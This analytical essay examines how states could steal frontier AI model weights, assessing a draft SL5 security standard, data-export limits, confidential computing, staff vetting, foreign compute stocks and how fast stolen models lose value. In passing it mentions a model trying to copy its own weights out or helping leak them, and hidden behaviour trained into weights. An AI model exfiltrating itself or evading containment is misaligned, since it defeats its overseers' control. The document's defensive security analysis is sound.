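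More copies and sites increase the risk of theft because a thief needs only one copy. A company that serves a popular model to millions of customers probably keeps its weights in many data centres. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 study whose co-author Edouard Harris warned that some sites then under construction could never be brought up to the necessary standard. A company may therefore be unable to secure its newest and largest sites quickly.

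Partners that host a company's models need the same scrutiny as the company itself. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post interprets this as including teams at its own cloud providers, whose staff can physically reach the machines. The post shows only that a breach of the promise is plausible, but its general point about hosting is sound.

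### Why a company's own rating can mislead

Companies benefit from looking secure, but honest mistakes in their self-assessments are probably the bigger problem. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low. In August it raised that February rating to low because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The bioweapon filters on those platforms had been off for almost a year, and the setting that disabled them had also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. The rating was for a different risk, but a rating of weight security can go wrong in the same way if it overlooks a system.

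The same report confirmed that Anthropic learned from an outside tip, not its own monitoring, that contractors had used its restricted Mythos Preview model without permission. A company can therefore rate its own security higher because its monitoring is poor.

A security official can also draw the wrong conclusion from a lack of visible theft. Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about an official at one lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The story is second-hand, but the mistake is easy to make when a thief would keep the model secret.

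Outside review would help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not request one for the August report, which covered information only up to 15 July. By December, the report's description of Anthropic's security was nearly five months old, which is a long time when a company is adding new sites and much stronger models.

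### The weakest holder sets the level

A state that wants frontier capability can usually choose which company to steal from. If several companies have models of similar quality, it can pick the one with the worst protection.

Suppose four companies hold comparable models, and a state's best operation has a 50 percent chance of success against each. Three of them then improve their security until the chance falls to 5 percent. If the state can mount only one operation, it will attack the fourth company and still have a 50 percent chance of success, so the other three companies' spending has not made the theft of a model any less likely. If it can attack all four independently, its chance of at least one success falls from about 94 percent to 57 percent. Once the fourth company makes the same improvement, the state's chance of stealing at least one model is 5 percent with a single operation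 and about 19 percent if it attacks all four.

In practice a state won't know exactly which company is weakest, and it may already have an agent inside a better protected one. Improving security at three of the four companies would therefore help somewhat even against a single operation. It would also protect whatever those three have that the fourth lacks.

The effective level of security therefore depends on which models count as comparable. If a state wants the best model in the world, only the security of the company that has it matters. A state that would accept a model six months behind the best has more companies to steal from, including some whose security nobody has publicly rated. Models whose weights are already public do not count as targets, since taking them is not theft.

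It is reasonable to start by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic are slightly below SL3, and that other holders of comparable models are no better. Google may well be better protected, given its long experience with state hackers, but that would not make it harder for a state to steal a model as good as Google's while OpenAI and Anthropic also have one.

Assuming SL3 could be too generous, because the holder with the weakest security may be closer to SL2. That would mostly add capable thieves other than states, since SL3 is not meant to stop states anyway. It would add states mainly because a criminal group or a lone employee could steal the weights and sell them to a government that could not have stolen them itself.

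## Judging what hardened security requires and when it could exist

No developer is publicly known to have secured its frontier models to SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to withstand state operations, so an assessor has to work mostly from plans. The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft numbered version 0.1. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit project founded in March 2025. About 100 specialists from AI companies, data-centre operators and government work on its technical side. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but this does not mean either company has agreed to adopt the draft.

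RAND's 2024 benchmark lists measures that SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues turn some of them into specific draft requirements, written as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a company could meet all of it and still lack many of the ordinary controls that SL5 also needs.

### The threat model

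The draft assumes an OC5 attack, in which about 1,000 experts work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They may hack the network, recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery, break into the building or pick up signals that the hardware leaks.

The draft's main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes SL5 much easier to reach, because a model that serves only the company's own researchers doesn't need an internet connection. The need for a connection was the main obstacle to SL5 in RAND's 2024 study, and the draft mostly leaves that obstacle unsolved.

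The draft lets each company decide which models need SL5 protection. It also covers research know-how and the models' inputs and outputs. It treats a model that might try to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but this first version has no measures specifically against this.

### Network isolation and the limit on outgoing data

The draft's network stream confines all work on protected models to a network with no outside connections. That network contains weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and do the work that needs direct access to them, such as training and inference. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Researchers send requests to the enclaves from the wider network, which can include offices in other cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not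 expose the data.

For weight theft, the most important requirement is probably a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit has to be in hardware, so that an attacker who takes over the enclave's software can't remove it. It then works even if nobody notices the attack.

Suppose a model's weights take up 4 terabytes (32 trillion bits), and the enclave can send out 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. Sending all the weights would take 32 million seconds, or about 370 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. A stolen model loses most of its advantage within about a year, so by then the thief would have something close to what is freely available.

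However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking models by a factor of more than 16 with little loss of ability, which would cut the 370 days to about 23. A company should therefore calculate its limit from the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief, not from the size of the file, and leave a margin for better compression later. The limit should also apply to the total data leaving all the enclaves that hold the same model.

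Restoring the full 370 days against 16-fold compression would require a limit of about 62 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 2,000 tokens of uncompressed text per second, enough for 40 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. This would be very tight for a company that wants thousands of agents doing research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, and they leave the actual figure open.

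### Buildings and chips

Limiting network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, so the physical stream adapts the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. It requires interlocking doors at every entrance to stop people from following others in. It forbids wireless devices, and it forbids windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy could use to work out what the computers are processing. Racks that hold protected models need shielding of 100 decibels, which weakens a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

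The machine stream depends on confidential computing because ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and in transit, and a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

Confidential computing protects data on an AI chip from the chip's host computer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software before anyone sends it weights. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the host from reading the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the data again before restoring the host's access. An intruder with full control of the host would see only encrypted data.

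Current chips do only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so they can't protect themselves independently. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. Under the draft, chips would need tamper protection wherever they hold unencrypted data and would have to encrypt everything they send each other.

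An attacker might also combine several permitted operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that leaks data. A research design from 2024 addresses this by having the chip check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a company could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of the blocks leaks anything. This approach needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software more complicated.

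### People and suppliers

In the personnel stream, every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical systems. All staff fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at the top two levels also go through interviews and reference checks. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

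Two-person rules are meant to catch what vetting misses. Two authorised people must approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be at the highest level. At least two such people must be in the rooms that house the protected network at all times, and they must escort everyone else, including suppliers' engineers.

These rules help a lot against a single spy and much less against two. If one of a company's 30 people at the highest level works for a foreign state, every possible pair still includes someone who doesn't. If two of them do, one of the 435 possible pairs consists of two spies, and they will try to get on the same shift. Assigning partners at random would make that harder. The US control catalogue the draft builds on suggests rotating these duties for the same reason.

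The supply chain stream requires companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect critical hardware for tampering and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. They also have to keep outside data in a separate area until they have screened it, because an attacker could plant material in it that makes a model misbehave. This screening matters more for preventing sabotage than theft, though a manipulated model might also help leak its own weights.

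### What hardening would cost

Research would slow down. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside a weight enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by AI models have to run elsewhere, in confined environments. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, so any transfer too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. That could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues offer only a speculative alternative, in which couriers exchange training updates once a day.

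In a talk two months after the task force began (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart warned that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubted that engineers would agree to live next to remote data centres, which may be why the draft allows offices elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much hardened security slows a company down, but even a moderate slowdown would matter in a close race. If a company is six months ahead of a rival and starts working 20 percent slower than the rival does, it loses its lead in two and a half years, or in one year if it works 50 percent slower. A company might accept the slowdown if its competitors did too, but would find it hard to justify alone.

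The effect on customers is a bigger limitation. The draft's network has no publicly accessible components, and in 2025 Thiergart listed as an open problem whether inference could continue at all at SL5. A company could keep its best model for internal use or sell access from less secure machines. If it sells access, a state can wait and steal the weights after release, so hardening would delay the theft by however long the model stayed internal.

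The sealed device that RAND proposed could solve this, but it still needs development. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank what the field should work on, and placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Until something like that module works at scale, anyone estimating theft should treat SL5 as realistic for internal models and unlikely for models on sale.

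Money is less of an obstacle. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a huge sum for security, but at its recent rate Anthropic alone spends about that much on compute and infrastructure each year. Nevo recommends building small pilot sites first, which would run models but not train them.

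### When it could be ready

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A profile of one of its engineers at MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes the team as building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies and aiming for 2028.

The target is for companies to have the option of activating SL5. For SL5 to protect a real model, the preparations have to be finished, a company has to decide to use them, and the activation has to work. If the preparations were complete at the end of 2028 and a company made its decision in mid-2029, SL5 would be in place about six months later, around the end of 2029. The six-month figure assumes that the buildings, chips and trained staff already exist, and a company that had not prepared would need years.

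Chips are probably the hardest part to speed up. Their makers have to include the security features before they finalise the design for manufacture, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that new features take years to develop. A company that requests them too late has to wait for another generation of chips. Secure buildings also take a long time, since much of the shielding has to go in during construction. So does a vetting programme, because a company has to train investigators, screen its existing staff and work out what the law allows. Software is easier to speed up, especially with AI writing much of it, but faster programming won't secure a chip that lacks the necessary features.

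Thiergart and colleagues name three open questions that could delay SL5 or change what it requires:

- Can private companies vet people well enough by themselves, or does the government have to be involved?
- Can anyone reliably detect harmful content in data from outside? The best available methods don't work well enough against sophisticated attackers.
- Can long-distance links between sites ever be safe from a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row? If not, training across distant sites may have to stop or rely on disks.

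The second question matters least for weight theft. An unfavourable answer to the third would make SL5 much more expensive for companies that train models across several sites, and so make them less likely to adopt it.

Progress so far gives little reason to expect the early end of the range. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and the December 2026 ratings that EconoTimes described were no higher than SL3. Both sets of ratings are rough, but they suggest that the companies gained no more than about one level in 18 months, and the remaining levels are harder. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says that AI research will likely be automated before SL5 exists unless something changes.

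SL4 could come sooner than SL5. Thiergart thinks only SL5 requires coordination across industry and government, so a determined company could probably protect a few internal models at SL4 in 2027 or 2028. It seems better to assume that SL5 will arrive in 2029 or later than in 2028. The chance that any company's best model has credible SL5 protection by the end of 2029 is perhaps 25 percent. It is that low mostly because companies may choose not to activate the protection.

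### How much the government must help

Nevo argues that a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to exist without US government support, and proposes that the government own the full-scale facilities. One reason is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, which weakens its incentive to secure the model.

Thiergart and colleagues are less certain. They describe their personnel rules as the closest private companies can get to government clearances, and leave open whether that is enough. In other areas, the government plainly has an advantage. It has stronger network encryption devices and access to trusted chip suppliers that private companies can't use without a government contract, and its officials can accredit secure rooms independently.

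But copying government methods wholesale would probably fail, because AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Thiergart also considers US clearance processes too slow for the industry. The government could therefore help most by giving companies information and technology they can't get elsewhere, without the usual clearance procedures.

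Employment law is one reason such help would matter. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the candidate can request a copy of the report. A company that suspects a candidate of working for a foreign intelligence service would not want them to see its evidence. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on whether to grant access.

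US policy has moved in this direction, but it mostly relies on companies' cooperation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships may include vetting staff, testing defences and joint research that companies can't do alone. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, but those are for national security agencies and depend on Congress funding them.

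Procurement gives the government more leverage. A defence law enacted in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it adopts and write them into its contracts. It also directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by states (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Contract rules could improve the security of models the Pentagon buys but leave a stronger model that a company keeps to itself no better protected.

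Companies have also started to hire their own experts. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported such hiring in November, including by OpenAI from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, which should help with insider threats, but they can't bring the government's databases or legal powers.

### Whether any system in use can resist a top-priority operation

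Some security specialists, including some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, think SL5 is unattainable at any price. Weights in daily use must be readable inside a chip. A top state service can spend years targeting the chips, the people who maintain the machines and the suppliers who build them, and it needs to succeed only once. Sceptics add that published lists of controls don't address many standard spying methods, and that isolation strict enough to work would nearly shut the company down. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent.

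Thiergart said in 2025 that companies could make attacks much more expensive, and that containing a dangerous AI system could buy time even if the containment eventually failed. The argument is strong against any promise of complete security, but she made no such promise. Delaying theft has a similar value. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model in any given year, and hardening cuts that to 20 percent. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft falls from about 88 percent to 49 percent. The state may well succeed eventually, but many of the models it would otherwise have stolen will be out of date by then.

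Delay also gives the company time to detect the theft. If the company catches a thief on day 100 of a 370-day transfer, the thief has only about 27 percent of the weights, and an incomplete model is worth far less than a whole one. But the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden long enough to finish such a transfer, so a limit on outgoing data is much less valuable without good monitoring.

Detection can still be useful after a theft. Brown and colleagues found that hidden marks in the weights are a cheap and effective way to show where a stolen model came from, if the developer can examine the copy. Such proof could support sanctions. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority.

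Isolation also changes the kind of operation a state needs to steal the weights. A capable service can get malware into an isolated network, as Stuxnet showed, but getting terabytes out probably requires a long, slow transfer or someone willing to carry a drive past guards. Even China or Russia can attempt only a limited number of such operations.

It makes sense to assume that SL5 reduces the chance of theft without eliminating it. An estimate of 10 to 50 percent for the chance that a top-priority operation succeeds within two years would cover most of the disagreement. The upper half fits better if the protection is new or nobody has tested it against a comparable attacker.

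### Telling real hardening from paperwork

A company could follow the draft closely and still be easy to steal from, because the draft leaves many decisions to the company. The company chooses which models to protect, how fast data may leave and how often to test whether weights can get out. Its own security chief or site manager certifies the secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification among their unresolved questions.

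| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are isolated | A network diagram | Outside inspectors have located every copy, and no internet-facing system holds the same weights |
| Outgoing data is limited | A written limit | The limit is in hardware, allows for compression and has held when testers tried to remove a dummy file |
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | A two-person policy | Logs show the system refusing requests from one person, including senior administrators |
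| Chips protect the weights in use | The company bought chips with the feature | The feature is on for the frontier model, and independent testers have attacked it |
| Staff vetting works | Completed forms | Some people have failed vetting or lost access, and the government has helped with checks |

The best single test would be a realistic attack. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. Companies would have to fix serious problems quickly. Commercial testers can't legally or practically do everything a foreign intelligence service would, so passing only their tests is weaker evidence of a company's security.

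Good outside audits of AI companies don't fully exist yet either. Gekker and colleagues list auditing methods and specifications for top-tier attack tests among the things the field still has to develop. They disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells such services. The need for outside audits still seems real, since the alternative is to trust companies' assessments of themselves.

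Outsiders can check whether a company's timetable is plausible. A company that claims SL5 in 2029 should by then have spent years on specialised buildings, chip features and security staff, and some of that will show up in planning documents, supplier announcements and job advertisements. Its researchers should also have had to change how they work. Even if the company has been certified, it is not at SL5 if they can still run any code they like on the weights from an ordinary office.

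## Working out what a state needs before stolen weights are useful

RAND claimed in 2024 that a thief who has a model's weights needs only the model's architecture and compute for inference. That is nearly right if the thief just wants the model to answer questions. RAND called unrestricted abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible", and nothing since has made it less so. But to become a capable actor, a state has to run the model at useful scale, which also takes good software and engineers. Within months, it also needs a way to replace the stolen copy as it becomes outdated.

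The architecture is rarely the obstacle. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, because many more people need to know it and an engineer can leave with it in their head. A commenter on Banerjee's post points out that the architecture is harder to infer from the weights if the file is just a list of numbers than if it keeps the structure of the original program. The thief also needs a few small files, such as the table that turns text into tokens, but somebody who has copied terabytes of weights has probably had a chance to copy those.

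### Chips with enough memory

An AI chip reads a model's weights repeatedly while generating an answer, so the weights have to be in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. The smallest version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires at least 18 H100s joined by fast links.

Analysts usually compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. The measure ignores memory, so it is a decent guide to how fast a state could run a stolen model but a worse guide to how many copies the state's chips could hold.

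China has far more chips than any other state with a strong reason to steal an American model, though estimates of its total vary widely. ChinaTalk estimated from the use of Chinese AI services that the country has at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if only 20 percent of the stock is running at a time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 for the chips smuggled into China through 2025, which it puts at roughly a third of the country's compute. This implies a total of about 2 million.

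A third method gives a higher figure for China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 very large sites hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed total. Together, these figures imply about 44 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 4.4 million in China, which is probably too high because some of the sites counted are still under construction. One to four million seems a reasonable range for China.

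The best measured single site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were operating there in November 2026, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

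China's shortage includes the high-bandwidth memory that a stolen model would occupy. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable memory in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. The shortage limits how many people a Chinese company can serve, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence service from taking over a small part of one data centre.

### Russia, Iran, North Korea and the middle powers

Russia has much less. Its best known AI supercomputers were three machines owned by Yandex, the country's leading internet company. They had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total when Yandex presented them in 2021, and an A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100. Ukrainian drones struck Yandex's data centres in October 2026, and Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably damaged all three supercomputers badly.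 Cleaning them could take months, and replacing the chips could take years. Drones also struck data centres owned by the state-controlled bank Sber, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

Buying replacements has become harder. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports a sharp fall in AI servers reaching Russia through parallel import, meaning import without the manufacturer's consent. Russia makes no advanced chips itself, and Vladimir Putin has acknowledged that a lack of electricity is also holding the industry back, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story. Huawei is not much help either. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that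 the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China.

But Russia has obtained AI servers despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server of that type holds eight top-end AI chips, so these shipments supplied nearly 9,000. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of Russia's total. Between 5,000 and 30,000 H100-equivalents seems plausible, but that is a guess.

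There are almost no public figures on how much computing power Iran and North Korea have. In 2021 Iran presented a national supercomputer called Simorgh that ran at about half a petaflop, roughly the theoretical peak of a single server with eight H100s. Iran may have bought better hardware since, and the wars of 2025 and 2026 may have destroyed some of it. A reasonable assumption for North Korea is hundreds of suitable chips at most, though even that is uncertain.

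Several middle powers have more AI chips than Russia. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips, Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000, and South Korea arranged in 2025 to buy more than 260,000 newer ones for its government and companies. These stocks are large for running a stolen model but small for developing a frontier one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputing as marginal.

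A state doesn't necessarily own or control the chips on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, stress that hosting an activity, or being home to the company behind it, doesn't establish that the government controls it. The Gulf states are the clearest case, since American companies own or supervise many of the chips there. A Gulf government that loaded a stolen American model onto those chips would run a large risk of getting caught.

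### How many copies a stock of chips could run

The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so this estimate of how many copies Horinger could run uses Kimi K3.1 Pro as a stand-in. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of fast memory, so 16 of them have about 2 terabytes, enough for the compressed weights plus about 650 gigabytes of working memory. At 16 chips per copy, 105,000 chips could run about 6,600 copies.

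One copy can handle many sessions at once because they share the weights and each adds only its own working memory. If we assume each session needs 20 gigabytes (long tasks can need more), each copy has room for 32 sessions and the site for about 210,000.

The same method works for other stocks of chips. The rows below assume that the chips do nothing else and that the servers shipped to Russia contained H100s.

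| Stock of chips | Copies, compressed (1.4 TB) | Copies, uncompressed (5.6 TB) | Sessions at once, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 105,000 Ascend 910C | 6,600 | 1,600 | 210,000 |
| JUPITER, about 24,000 chips | 1,200 | 300 | 31,000 |
| Servers reportedly shipped to Russia in 2024, about 8,900 chips | 370 | 90 | 9,600 |
| Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips | 270 | 70 | 7,100 |

These are upper limits set by memory. If every session is busy at the same moment, the chips may be too slow to run each one at a decent speed, and the real number could easily be several times lower. A stolen model might also be larger than Kimi, and one three times the size would leave room for about a third as many copies.

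Even so, the figures for Russia are surprisingly high. Most observers dismiss it as an AI power, but it could run thousands of sessions of a stolen frontier model on servers from a single smuggling route. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) makes a sound case about Russia's chances of building such models, but using a stolen one requires far less than building one.

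By the same arithmetic, a small operation of a thousand sessions would need 39 copies on 117 servers, or 936 chips. At about $270,000 per server, the price in the Bloomberg story, the servers would cost roughly $32 million. Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the operation would need around 1.4 megawatts, which any state can supply. North Korea could easily pay for this with stolen cryptocurrency, but it would have trouble finding a seller and getting the servers into the country.

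### Software and engineers

Software is a smaller obstacle than it was when RAND made its claim. Free programs can now run large models efficiently, and developers of open-weight models have already adapted them to models with trillions of weights. If the stolen model resembles those, most of the software work is already done. A model with an unusual architecture, or one built for Google's or Amazon's own chips, would take longer to get running because the thief would have to rewrite and test the parts that differ.

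The choice of chip also matters for China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. These flaws mostly discourage people from training models on the chips, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run inference for popular open models. China could also avoid the software problems by using some of its many Nvidia chips.

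Russia seems to have enough engineers who could run a stolen model. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports, citing the newspaper Kommersant, that companies are adopting Chinese models partly because they can run them on infrastructure inside Russia. Doing so takes nearly the same skills as running a stolen model. Perhaps five to ten good engineers could get a stolen model working, and a few dozen could maintain a large deployment. AI coding tools reduce both numbers, and once one copy of the stolen model is running, engineers can use it to help with the remaining work.

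The developer might have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, so a cautious intelligence service would want to test the model before trusting it with secret work, and to keep it off any network that could reveal where it is. A company running an open model could skip these precautions.

### How fast a stolen model ages

Stolen weights stay the same while everybody else's models improve. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights. At that rate, if a model took $500 million of compute to train when a state stole it, somebody else could train an equally good one for $250 million eight months later and for about $63 million after two years.

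Meanwhile, the stolen model falls behind newer ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods bring about a threefold gain each year and that training compute grows about fivefold. Together, these rates would give the best new model about 15 times the effective compute of the stolen one after a year, and nearly four times after six months. These figures are only a rough guide, because effective compute doesn't translate neatly into usefulness and the rate for better methods comes from models up to 2023. Releases in 2026 suggest that models now age at least as fast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and had Mythos 5 by August, so anyone who stole the preview in April would have been a model behind within about four months.

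How much this matters depends on what the state wants the model for. A model that can help a weapons laboratory solve a design problem today can still do so in 2029. If the state wants to find flaws in other countries' software, the model loses much of its value once the defenders run a newer one over the same code. If the state wants to count as a capable actor, which by definition means keeping up with the frontier, a reasonable estimate is that one theft lasts six to twelve months.

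A state can keep its stolen copy useful somewhat longer by improving it. Fine-tuning a model and building better tools around it cost little compared with training, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these methods let small teams get more out of public models. They should work on a stolen model too. This might add a few months, but the copy will still fall behind the models of companies that do the same to a stronger base model.

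Stealing again would help more, because a service that still has access to the company can take each new model as it appears, and only the first theft requires it to set up hardware and software from scratch. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security after a theft, though he also says many chances wouldn't surprise him. Companies can respond only to a theft they notice, so under current security a quiet thief seems more likely to get many chances.

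### Why know-how can matter more, and is harder to guard

To stay current in the long run, a state needs to train good models itself, and that takes know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the benefit of a stolen insight a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. Stealing the technique before publication would not have given a state a model, but it would have improved every model the state trained afterwards.

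The value of stolen training methods depends heavily on how many chips the thief has. If better methods triple the effect of training compute each year, stealing a year's worth of them makes 100,000 training chips as good as 300,000. A state with 1,000 chips would get the equivalent of 3,000, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Stolen methods would therefore mostly help China. Russia, Iran and North Korea would gain little from them unless they sold or traded them to someone with more chips.

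Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how good methods can help a developer short of chips. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget. That comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, since its published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, while analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The case also isn't evidence of stolen insights.

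Insights are harder to guard than weights mainly because they are small and in many places at once. A company can forbid anyone to keep weights on a laptop, which removes a whole group of attacks, but it can't do the same with a training method that exists in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who use it. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a model's answers or speed.

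A limit on outgoing data is the strongest defence for weights in the draft SL5 standard, but it does almost nothing to stop the theft of training methods. A connection slow enough to delay the theft of 4 terabytes of weights by a year would still take less than a second to send out a 100-kilobyte document describing how the company trained them.

The 20 experts in the 2026 study rated human methods, such as recruiting staff or getting them to talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, even OC1, the lowest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as the main defence, dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At its strictest, this means no remote work on the protected insights, travel restrictions and possibly living on site. Researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so these rules would hurt an AI company more than the rules for guarding weights,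 and the experts disagreed about whether the protection justifies that harm.

A spy can take only so much this way. A large training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the people who built it know which parts fail and why. Some insights are also worth stealing for only a few weeks, because other companies soon find them. Still, Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets too. If he is right, China might get the weights and the secrets in one operation, without having to rely on repeated theft.

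### What earlier thefts of technology suggest

In the best known theft of a technology, the Soviet Union stole the design of the American plutonium bomb and saved itself a few years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

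After stealing the design of the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one, largely because it had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. It had excellent physicists, who checked what the spies brought in.

Pakistan took longer. A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, and returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan probably didn't have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb until the mid-1980s, about ten years later. It had to buy or make thousands of precise parts and learn to keep the centrifuges spinning. Libya started buying centrifuges and designs from Khan's network in the late 1990s and still had produced no enriched uranium when it gave up the programme in December 2003.

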